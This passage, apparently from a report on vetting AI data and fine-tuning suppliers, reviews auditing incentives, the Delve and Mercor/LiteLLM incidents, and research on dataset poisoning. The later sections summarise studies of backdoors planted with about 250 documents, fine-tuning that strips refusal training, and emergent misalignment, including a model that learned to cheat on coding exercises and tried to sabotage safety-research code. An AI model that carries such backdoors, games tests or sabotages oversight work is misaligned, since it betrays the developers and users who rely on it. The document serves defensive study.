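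The most basic limit on third-party vetting is that it assumes the company does not want the bribe. In the second OECD study, senior managers were involved in 87 of the 115 cases, or about 75%. JD Supra describes how Sargeant Marine used sham consulting contracts and offshore accounts to bribe officials in Brazil, Venezuela and Ecuador, and later settled for $16.6 million. Sending the consultants a questionnaire would have been pointless, since they were doing what the company paid them to do. An AI developer can have the same motive to look away, like the purchasing manager at Tarn who preferred not to ask who wrote Quill's answers.

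### Do compliance programmes change conduct?

Critics have long suspected that many compliance programmes exist for show. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued that there was little evidence that internal compliance structures deterred misconduct, and that they might largely serve to make companies look legitimate and reduce their liability. This is plausible because codes of conduct, training courses and questionnaires are easy for a court or prosecutor to see, and a company can produce all of them without turning down any profitable deals.

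Healy and Serafeim (2016) tested this suspicion in *An Analysis of Firms' Self-Reported Anticorruption Efforts*. The campaign group Transparency International had rated 480 large companies on what they disclosed about their anti-corruption efforts. Healy and Serafeim compared each company's rating with the one predicted from its country, industry and other characteristics. Companies that scored worse than predicted later appeared more often in news stories about corruption. Their sales also grew faster in highly corrupt regions, although that growth was less profitable. Healy and Serafeim concluded that, on average, the disclosures reflected real efforts.

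The study is evidence against the strongest version of Krawiec's criticism, but much of the criticism still applies. Companies with honest managers may both write better policies and pay fewer bribes, so the policies need not have caused the difference. The ratings also cover anti-corruption efforts as a whole, so they cannot isolate the effect of vetting third parties.

Using a programme is a more direct way to find out whether it is cosmetic. For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines that almost 250 companies provided for reporting misconduct. Roughly a fifth of them had some obstacle to making a report. DOJ's reply to the criticism is similar, in that its prosecutors ask whether a programme works in practice. But they usually ask after a bribe has come to light, and they see only the companies under investigation.

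### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Hiring an outsider does not solve the problem if the outsider wants to please the company. In the second OECD study, accountants or auditors were involved in 40 of the 115 bribery cases, most commonly by making the books look lawful. A Dutch construction company bribed officials in Saudi Arabia and Suriname between 1996 and 2003. Dutch authorities found that its auditor, KPMG, had deliberately conducted the audit in a way that let the company conceal its payments to foreign agents. In 2013, KPMG agreed to pay €7 million.

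The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and send the results to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different arrangement.

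In the new system, the researchers made several changes at once. They randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the factories without warning the auditors. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

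Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the repeat measurements showed 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' skill or character.

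Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest average improvement relative to how widely the factories' readings varied. The biggest polluters made most of the reductions.

Because the treatment combined several reforms, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The results also don't carry over directly to bribery, because an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions but has no comparable way to check a consultant's payments. The factories also faced a regulator that could penalise them or shut them down. The trial does show that the same audit, by the same people, can be close to worthless or fairly accurate depending on whom the auditor has to please.

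*The Integrity of Private Third-party Compliance Monitoring* (Short and Toffel, 2016) discusses research on nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in 66 countries, at factories that supply Western brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, when they had visited the factory before, and when the team had less training. These are correlations, and some factories may have improved between visits. Even so, when a buyer sends the same inspector every year, a fall in reported violations is not reliable evidence that conditions have improved.

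Accurate findings are useful only if someone acts on them. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) studied Nike's inspections of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries and found that monitoring alone had produced limited results. Conditions improved more when Nike also helped suppliers tackle causes such as poor scheduling. Buyers can also make some difference by insisting on a specific change. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports a randomised trial covering 84 factories in Bangladesh, in which a group of clothing brands made suppliers comply with a law requiring safety committees. Compliance rose, and measures of safety improved slightly.

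This research supports checking suppliers, but it gives little support to the cheapest kind of check. An audit is more informative when the auditor does not depend on the supplier for work and knows that someone may repeat the test. Many AI developers rely on reports from auditors who do depend on the supplier for work.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

A technology supplier with 500 customers can't easily let all of them inspect its systems, so it usually hires an accounting firm to examine its security once and gives the resulting report to anyone considering buying from it. The most common report of this kind in the United States is SOC 2, which follows standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It contains an accountant's opinion, a description of the supplier's systems and a list of the controls the supplier says it uses. Many suppliers' websites wrongly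 call it a certificate.

Every SOC 2 report covers security, including who can log in, how the supplier approves changes to its software and how it responds to an attack. The supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). The standards set general goals, and the supplier chooses its own controls to meet them.

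There are two types of report. A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Suppose Lathe, the company that fine-tunes Tarn's model, has a rule that departing employees lose their access within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountant would check that the rule exists and makes sense. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would also check when Lathe closed the accounts of some of the people who left during the period.

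A careful buyer therefore prefers a Type 2 report and reads past the opinion at the front. The report may cover only one of the supplier's products, and it may leave out the cloud company that runs the supplier's servers. It may also list things the customer has to do for the controls to work, and it shows where the accountant found that a control had failed. A report on a period that ended in March provides no evidence about how the supplier handled an employee's departure in June.

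Even an excellent report from an accountant leaves out most of what Tarn needs to know about its suppliers' work. The accountant could confirm that Quill restricts access to its database without checking whether a pharmacist wrote the answers in it. Lathe could control every login and still return a model with a backdoor, because the accountant does not test the model's behaviour.

The supplier also chooses and pays the accountant, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. There are some safeguards, since accountants need a licence, other accountants review their work, and a firm that signs a false report may lose its reputation. A large, well-known firm has more to lose than an obscure one. But most buyers can't repeat the accountant's tests, and many want the report mainly to complete their own checklist. Suppliers then have a strong incentive to look for the fastest and cheapest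 report.

### The Delve affair

Delve, an American start-up, used AI to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and show that they met other standards, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It promised results in days instead of months and had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*.

In March 2026 an anonymous group writing as DeepDelver accused the company Delve of faking compliance by producing false evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). DeepDelver described the supposedly US-based auditors as Indian "certification mills" that approved whatever they received. The group also alleged that customers received "fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened" (quoted in The American Bazaar).

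According to ComplianceHub, the main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet containing hundreds of clients' draft audit reports. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical and shared a typing error.

Delve denied the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated" and said no sensitive data had been exposed, Infinity Compliance reports. The company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

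The template defence is partly convincing. Accountants reuse standard wording, and two small software companies that rent the same cloud services may have similar controls. Drafts may also contain text that an auditor would change later. A shared typing error shows only that the text had a common source, which Delve does not dispute. Templates would explain identical test results, or conclusions written before an auditor had seen any evidence, much less well. The best way to settle the matter would be to examine the working papers, which should record what the auditors requested, received and tested.

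Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company, and a class action followed, according to WeMoral. Neither proves the allegations, because a lawsuit is itself an accusation and an investor can leave to protect its own reputation. Commentators repeated the allegations but could not confirm them. Blake Oliver wrote that they were specific enough to take seriously but unverified. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* blames a market that had turned the reports into "a checkbox exercise". Delve's customer list is also uncertain. Inc. named the AI company Lovable among clients that were moving to rivals, while Infinity Compliance reported that Lovable said it was not a Delve customer.

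Companies that accepted reports obtained through Delve have a problem whatever a court decides. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that they may face liability and regulatory scrutiny if the reports prove flawed. Their position is similar to that of Company A, whose questionnaires and contract promises did not protect it. Before March 2026, a buyer could at least say it had no reason to doubt such a report. A buyer that still accepts one without asking who tested what has failed to resolve a red flag.

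One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, whose open-source software connects other companies' applications to AI models. In the same month as the allegations, attackers released versions of that software containing malicious code. A questionable report does not let an attacker in, so the question is whether an honest audit would have kept the attackers out.

A sound Type 2 report might have helped, because it would have covered how LiteLLM controlled access to its systems and approved software changes. If too many people or programs had been able to publish a new version, a good auditor could have noticed, and LiteLLM could have fixed the weakness before anyone exploited it.

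A SOC 2 auditor tests a sample of past events against controls the company chose. The audit can miss the theft of a valid publishing key, because every approval in the sample can be genuine and the theft may happen after the audit period ends. The report also wouldn't change when a malicious version appeared. A customer that waited for someone to examine each new version's code before installing it would have been better protected than one that relied on a flawless SOC 2 report.

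## What can change at a data vendor after it is approved?

When an AI developer approves a data vendor, it approves a company with particular owners, staff and security. The vendor then makes many deliveries, and any of them can be bad even if nothing about the company has changed. Anti-bribery practice mostly examines the company, because a sales agent produces little to inspect besides status reports and invoices. A data vendor's product is used directly to train the model, so the developer has to check each batch as well as the vendor.

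### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI began in 2016 by organising large numbers of contractors to label text and images, and later recruited people with nursing degrees and doctorates for harder tasks. Its customers included Google, OpenAI and Meta, which compete with one another. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake. It also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for its new AI unit (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*).

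Scale's other customers had reason to worry that Meta would learn their plans from their orders. The instructions to contractors are especially revealing, because they show how a developer defines a good answer. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Google planned to cut ties with Scale and that Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back.

Google's reported decision is better evidence that a change of owner drives customers away than OpenAI's reaction is. Just after the deal, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, indicated that the company would keep working with Scale, saying that it did not want to "ice the ecosystem because acquisitions are going to happen". Days later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out, but said that this had begun before Meta invested, that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI needed more specialised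 expertise. Forbes had already reported that OpenAI's work with Scale had been shrinking for months.

Ordinary vendor checks could easily have missed why the deal mattered. Screening owners against sanctions lists would not have flagged Meta, and a contract that required a new check only when someone bought a majority of the vendor would not have covered a 49% stake. For a data vendor, a better trigger for a new check would be an investment of any size by a competitor of the customer, or the departure of a senior person to a competitor.

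A new check could establish who at the vendor can see a customer's orders and whether the new shareholder has a right to any of that information. It could do little about what departing employees already know, because confidentiality agreements may stop them from handing over documents, but nobody can audit what they remember. A customer that wants to limit this exposure has to do so from the start, for example by dividing its orders among several vendors so that none sees the whole project.

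### The Mercor breach

By the time of the Meta deal, OpenAI was relying more on newer vendors such as Mercor, according to an unnamed source Metz cites. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data, and in October 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. Five months later, an intruder got into its systems through a piece of free software.

The software was LiteLLM, whose maker had used Delve for its compliance certificates. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the cause to the automated system that prepared new versions of LiteLLM. This system ran Trivy, a separate tool that scans code for security problems, without specifying which version to use. It also ran every step in one shared environment that held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM.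 When attackers tampered with Trivy, the scanner could read those credentials and pass them on.

On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers began publishing two tampered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. The malicious code searched a computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the release to 27 March, but the notices from LiteLLM and Mercor both indicate the 24th.

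A customer that read LiteLLM's public source code would have found no sign of the attack, because the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI and did not change the source. The public discussion page was also unreliable. FutureSearch, the outside company that first reported the problem to PyPI, noted in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the owner's account had closed the public warning as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. It concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the account.

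Forty minutes was long enough to reach many companies. The Next Web puts LiteLLM's downloads at 97 million a month, or about 90,000 every 40 minutes on average, although many of those would have been of older, clean versions. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* is an AI-written summary, so its count of affected organisations is weak evidence. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

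Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) told affected experts that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and had downloaded personal data. The intrusion therefore continued for days after the tampered versions had disappeared, presumably because the stolen keys still worked. The letter also described LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", which fits Trivy better. Customers need precise details of such an incident to find out whether they or their other suppliers use the same software.

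Accounts of what the intruder took differ widely. Mercor (2026) says that the breach affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and no employee data. It says the effect on customers was also very limited, since many have the work done on their own platforms. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data. According to The Next Web, the hackers' claims and court filings describe 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Nolan (2026) also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

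The extortionist has an incentive to exaggerate the breach, and the vendor has an incentive to play it down. Both accounts could still be partly right, because three terabytes of video might concern relatively few people. Mercor says it gave each customer findings specific to that customer, so the customers probably know more than the public.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. Meta later said that it had ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. But Mercor announced on 25 June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". Both statements can be true only if Mercor did not count Meta as a frontier lab or was describing a period before Meta left.

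The same incident led one customer to leave and, if Mercor is right, others to buy more. Neither decision was necessarily careless. A customer whose contractors worked entirely on its own platform may have lost nothing, while another may have had its labelling instructions on Mercor's servers.

The breach also prompted lawsuits, including at least seven class actions by 22 April, according to Bindley (2026) in the *Wall Street Journal*. In some, workers also allege that Mercor monitored them, shared their data with clients and used recordings of their interviews to train AI without properly telling them. Mercor denies the allegations. If a court upheld them, customers might discover that they had no right to some of the data they had bought, a problem that would have existed without the breach.

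Mercor has kept changing since the breach. In July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds practice environments for AI agents and in which Mercor's chief executive had invested (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). In November it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. Its chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that Mercor has opened offices in New York and London and is selling to ordinary businesses as well as AI laboratories. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and seek customers there, including Chinese AI developers.

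A developer that approved Mercor in October 2025 and relied on the same file in December 2026 would have missed several reasons to ask new questions. Most of these changes are normal for a growing company, and none is evidence of wrongdoing.

| Change at Mercor | Question for a customer to ask |
|---|---|
| An intruder had access for up to a week in March 2026 | What did the intruder see of our projects, and could they have altered any data? |
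| Mercor bought Deeptune | Can Deeptune's staff and systems now reach our work? |
| New investors arrived, including Nvidia and Salesforce | Does any investor compete with us, and what information does it receive? |
| Mercor began serving many more kinds of business | How does Mercor keep what it learns from us away from other customers? |
| Mercor plans to seek customers in China | Will the same experts and managers work for them and for us? |

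The question about other customers matters because a vendor can use what it learns from one customer in its work for another. Foody presents this as an advantage, writing of laboratories and businesses that "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." A customer may welcome this if the vendor has learned how to recruit good chemists, but may be less happy if it has learned how that customer's own model fails.

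The public accounts of the Mercor breach describe theft and do not mention changes to the data that Mercor delivered. But an intruder who can copy a file can sometimes edit it too, so a customer would have to examine the data to rule out tampering.

### Datasets that change by themselves

Some datasets can change without anyone editing the file. Image collections are often too large to distribute easily, and the images belong to other people, so the publisher may release only a list of web addresses with a caption for each. Each developer then downloads whatever images are at those addresses that day, so two developers with the same list can end up with different data.

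*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how someone could exploit this. Website owners often let their domain names expire, and anyone can then buy the names and decide what appears at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2022 they could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for $60. For LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, that is about 40,000 images. They warned the datasets' maintainers and suggested defences, including the file fingerprints described below.

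They also examined datasets built from periodic copies of a website, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a copy made before they remove it will still contain it. A developer could inspect the live page, find it accurate, and still train its model on the vandalized version.

### LAION-5B

A dataset can also become unacceptable because people learn something new about it. In March 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of almost six billion web addresses of images, with captions. Developers widely used parts of it, including to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

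In December 2023, about 21 months after the release, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand. LAION took the dataset offline, and in August 2024 it published a cleaned version. It had removed 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations that keep lists of known abuse images.

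Roughly one in 1.8 million entries was suspected abuse material. Someone who looked at 10,000 random images would have had about a 0.6% chance of finding one. Thiel found them by using LAION's own scores for likely unsafe content to narrow the search, then comparing images with databases of known abuse material. This also spared people from looking at images that are illegal to possess in many countries.

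A developer that downloaded LAION-5B in 2022 might have held illegal material for more than a year while every check on LAION as an organisation found nothing wrong. Databases of known abuse images also grow, so a dataset that passes a comparison against them one year may fail the next, even if its contents haven't changed. That is a reason to repeat the comparison on stored data, although the developer may have trained a model on the data before a repeat comparison finds a match.

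### How little bad data is enough

The illegal images were in LAION-5B because they were on the web, whereas someone who poisons a dataset adds material to change how a model behaves. It was once natural to assume that the attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would make models trained on very large datasets comparatively safe.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues published evidence against this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added a small number of documents to the text, meant to plant a simple backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

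About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up around 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

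Gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice, so the study does not establish that 250 documents could make a model recommend the wrong dose of a particular drug. Leading models also have far more than 13 billion weights, and their developers train them further after pretraining, which may weaken a backdoor. The attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset, which may be difficult for an outsider but easy for an employee of the data vendor or an intruder with the vendor's keys.

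The result undermines the common practice of specifying data quality as a maximum percentage of faulty documents. If a contract allows faults in up to 0.1% of five million documents, the vendor could deliver 5,000 bad documents and still meet the standard. That is 20 times the number that sufficed in the experiment. A percentage limit works well for spelling mistakes, where a few more do little harm, but meeting it is almost no evidence that the data is free of deliberate tampering.

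### Checks on each delivery

The simplest check is to keep a fixed copy of every delivery and compute its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. Tarn, the invented maker of the pharmacists' assistant, could record the hash of each monthly file from Quill on arrival and compute it again before Lathe begins the fine-tuning. A mismatch would mean the file had been altered or damaged in between. If Quill sends a "corrected" version of an old batch, Tarn can compare it with its own copy and see which answers changed.

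A hash cannot show whether the data was good to begin with. If a freelancer at Quill enters a wrong dose before Quill hashes the file, the hash will still match. The hash also has to reach the customer separately from the data, since an intruder who can replace a file on Quill's website can probably replace the hash next to it. When the dataset is a list of web addresses, a website that resizes a picture changes its hash, so a developer that rejects every mismatch will lose many harmless images.

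Companies that had set their systems to keep using an earlier version of LiteLLM escaped the attack, because their computers never fetched the tampered versions. But a matching fingerprint did not protect companies that automatically accepted each new version, because the attackers had published with genuine credentials. After the attack, Dholakia and Jaff announced plans to wait before upgrading the tools that LiteLLM uses, so that there is time to investigate a new version. Tarn could also wait before using new data from Quill, since it rarely needs the data on the day it arrives.

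#### Random sampling

Someone has to examine the content to judge its quality, and usually there is only time to examine a sample. If a share *p* of the items is bad and a reviewer examines *n* random items, the chance of missing every bad one is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. When 5% of the items are bad, a sample of 100 misses them all only about 0.6% of the time, so sampling is a good way to detect widespread carelessness.

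Reviewing a sample is a poor way to find rare items. Suppose a dataset of five million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, so that the poisoned share, *p*, is 0.00005, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each document in the sample.

| Documents in the sample | Chance of finding at least one poisoned document | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 5% | 33 hours |
| 10,000 | About 39% | 333 hours |
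| 60,000 | About 95% | 2,000 hours |

Reviewing the sample in the last row would take one person more than a year, and that sample is large enough only if the reviewer recognises every poisoned document on sight. If reviewers miss half of them, the sample has to be about twice as large for the same result.

Tarn has much smaller files but faces a similar difficulty. If five of the 4,000 answers in a monthly delivery contain a misplaced decimal point, a random sample of 200 has only about a 23% chance of including any of them. A computer could instead compare every dose in the file with a standard drug reference and pass any mismatches to a pharmacist. A targeted check like this covers the whole delivery, as Thiel's comparison with known images did, but it finds only faults that somebody thought to look for. Tarn would do well to have someone read a random sample too, because a reader may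 notice a problem that no one anticipated.

#### Machine-written and copied work

A customer that pays for human expertise may receive a chatbot's output instead. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that between 33% and 46% of online workers given a summarising task had used a language model. The study was small and was done when such tools were new. The temptation has presumably grown since, because chatbots have become much better at the work. If Quill's freelancers do this, Tarn's assistant will learn another model's mistakes from text that Tarn believes pharmacists wrote.

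Software for detecting machine-written text is unreliable for judging individual answers. Suppose 40 of Quill's 4,000 answers come from a chatbot. A detector that catches 90% of machine-written answers and wrongly flags 2% of human ones will flag 36 of the chatbot's answers and about 79 written by people, so more than two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. The errors may also affect some writers more than others. *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that the detectors of the time flagged, on average, more than half of a set of essays by non-native speakers.

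The same detector is more useful for comparing whole deliveries. If it flags about 2% of answers every month and then flags 30%, something has probably changed at Quill, even if nobody can tell which answers are affected. Tarn can treat the jump as a red flag and ask Quill to explain it. Records of how long people took on each answer also help, since a pharmacist who submits a detailed answer every 20 seconds probably isn't writing them. Neither check will catch a freelancer who edits a chatbot's answers slowly and carefully.

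Copying is easier to detect, because a computer can search for long runs of identical words within a delivery, in earlier deliveries and on the public web. The search will find answers that a vendor has sold twice or taken from a textbook, but it may miss a paraphrase and cannot cover books or private databases that the computer has no access to.

A vendor can also use AI openly and for good reasons. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. A company can use AI for recruiting or checking, and Mercor's experts are contractors rather than employees, so the figure does not suggest that their answers come from machines. A contract promising "human" data should therefore specify which steps a person must do.

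#### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where each item came from, who made it and when, what permission covers its use, and what anyone has done to it since. A customer can use it to find every answer written by a freelancer who turns out to be a fraud, or to notice that half of this month's writers joined last week. It also helps in licence disputes.

Such records are often poor. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the history of more than 1,800 text datasets. They found that popular dataset-hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and that more than half of the licences they did state were wrong. These were mostly public datasets, and a vendor paid under contract may take more care.

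Even a complete record is the vendor's own account, like the questionnaires in a bribery investigation. Tarn could check Quill's record by picking ten answers at random and calling the pharmacists who are said to have written them. DOJ and the SEC recommend a similar check for consultants, confirming that the third party did the work. Quill may refuse on privacy grounds, so Tarn's contract should include an audit right that covers such calls.

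Keeping better records of people also gives hackers more to steal. The identity documents and recorded interviews that the hackers claimed to have taken from Mercor are the kind of material a vendor collects to prove that its experts are real. A customer that demands stronger proof of identity should also ask how long the vendor keeps those records. In many cases the vendor could check a licence number, record the result and delete the document.

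#### Lists of subcontractors

Quill may pass some of its work to another company, which may in turn hire freelancers through a third. A list of subcontractors lets Tarn check them for the same problems it looks for in Quill, such as a competitor among the owners. Tarn can also require Quill to announce changes to the list in advance. But a vendor that secretly outsources work to a company will leave that company off the list, and only the other checks, such as the telephone calls, are likely to reveal it.

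Free software is easier to overlook. Mercor may have had no contract with the makers of LiteLLM, who may have had none with the makers of Trivy. A complete list of the companies Mercor paid could therefore have omitted both. For this reason, security specialists recommend a software bill of materials, which lists the programs a system contains and their versions.

Such a list would not have warned anyone before the attack, because LiteLLM was a normal and popular program until 10:39 UTC on 24 March. But that afternoon, a laboratory with up-to-date lists from its data vendors could have seen which of them used LiteLLM and asked whether they had installed a new version that day. A vendor that had done so could have replaced its passwords and keys at once, when the intruder at Mercor still had up to six days of access left.

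## What should be tested when another company fine-tunes a model?

A pharmacist can find mistakes in Quill's data by reading it, but nobody can find mistakes in Lathe's weights that way, so Tarn has to test the model Lathe sends back. It also has to test every new version, because vetting Lathe as a company reveals nothing about a model Lathe hasn't trained yet. DOJ and the SEC similarly advise companies to do a fresh check on each deal, even with a distributor they already know.

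### What goes out and what comes back

Tarn gives Lathe the original weights, Quill's answers and a description of the job. Lathe formats the answers, decides how strongly each one should adjust the weights and how many times the model should go through them, and runs the training. It may save several copies during training and deliver the one that does best on Lathe's own tests. It may also add its own examples, for instance to stop the model from forgetting how to hold a conversation. These choices all affect the result, but few of them are visible in the file Tarn receives.

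Full fine-tuning changes almost every weight a little. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition, the adapter. Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers. For each table *W* that it adapts, LoRA adds the product of two narrow tables, *B* and *A*, so the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 16 columns wide and *A* is 16 rows high, together they contain 131,072, less than 1% as many.

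Tarn could ask Lathe to return only the adapter and attach it to its own copy of the original model. This would prevent Lathe from substituting a different base model or averaging in a third one, but even a small adapter can change behaviour a great deal. With a hosted service, Tarn would get no file. Hospitals would blame Tarn for a bad answer either way. Under EU law, a company that modifies a model heavily enough can also take on a provider's duties.

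### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how well this training survives fine-tuning. They gave models 330 harmful instructions before fine-tuning and again afterward, and had GPT-4 score how fully each answer complied.

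Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised its rate of fully harmful answers from about 2% to 89%. More important for an honest customer, fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, also raised the rate, from about 6% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16% for Meta's Llama 2.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) trained 15 open-weight models on a single prompt, a request for a fake news article that could cause panic, and rewarded the answers that complied most directly. In a test covering 44 kinds of harm, the share of requests that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with rose from 13% to 93%. This was a deliberate attack, so although it shows that a small amount of training can remove a safeguard, it doesn't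 show how often routine fine-tuning does.

Harmless-looking training data varies in how much it damages a model's safety. In *What Is in Your "Safe" Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) picked 100 examples that a human reader would have had no reason to object to, but that resembled harmful examples in their effect on the weights. Many were lists or mathematics problems. After training on these, Llama 2 complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after training on random examples.

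Medical models have had this problem too. *MedSafetyBench* (Han and colleagues, 2024) found that publicly available medical models fell short of medical safety standards. Further training on examples of safe answers made them safer without reducing their medical performance. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that a few hundred safety examples made models considerably safer, but too many made them refuse reasonable questions that merely sounded dangerous. Such refusals would be a serious fault for Tarn, since a pharmacist may urgently need to know how much paracetamol is lethal.

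### Narrow training with wide effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training data never mentions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. The model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. It produced such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time on a wider set they had fixed in advance.

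In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user said it was for teaching a computer security class. The model trained on this data behaved normally. The harm therefore seems to come from the apparent intention to deceive rather than from the code, and two datasets with identical answers can have very different effects.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced the same effect with bad advice on medicine and other subjects, with up to 40% of answers misaligned. The smallest possible adapter was enough. These datasets consisted entirely of bad advice, so the results don't show that five misplaced decimal points would make Tarn's assistant broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers mixed good and bad examples and found that the bad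 ones had to make up a substantial share to cause the effect. They could also reverse the damage with a few hundred good examples, so a customer that notices the problem can probably fix it with little extra training.

Noticing a problem may be harder. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model ways to cheat on programming exercises, then trained it on exercises where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, and in 12% of trials it also tried to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks. If Tarn's assistant will look up patient records and draft orders, testing it only with short questions could miss this kind of failure.

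A model can also pick up traits from data with no visible connection to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told one model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they trained a second copy of the original model on those sequences, it named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

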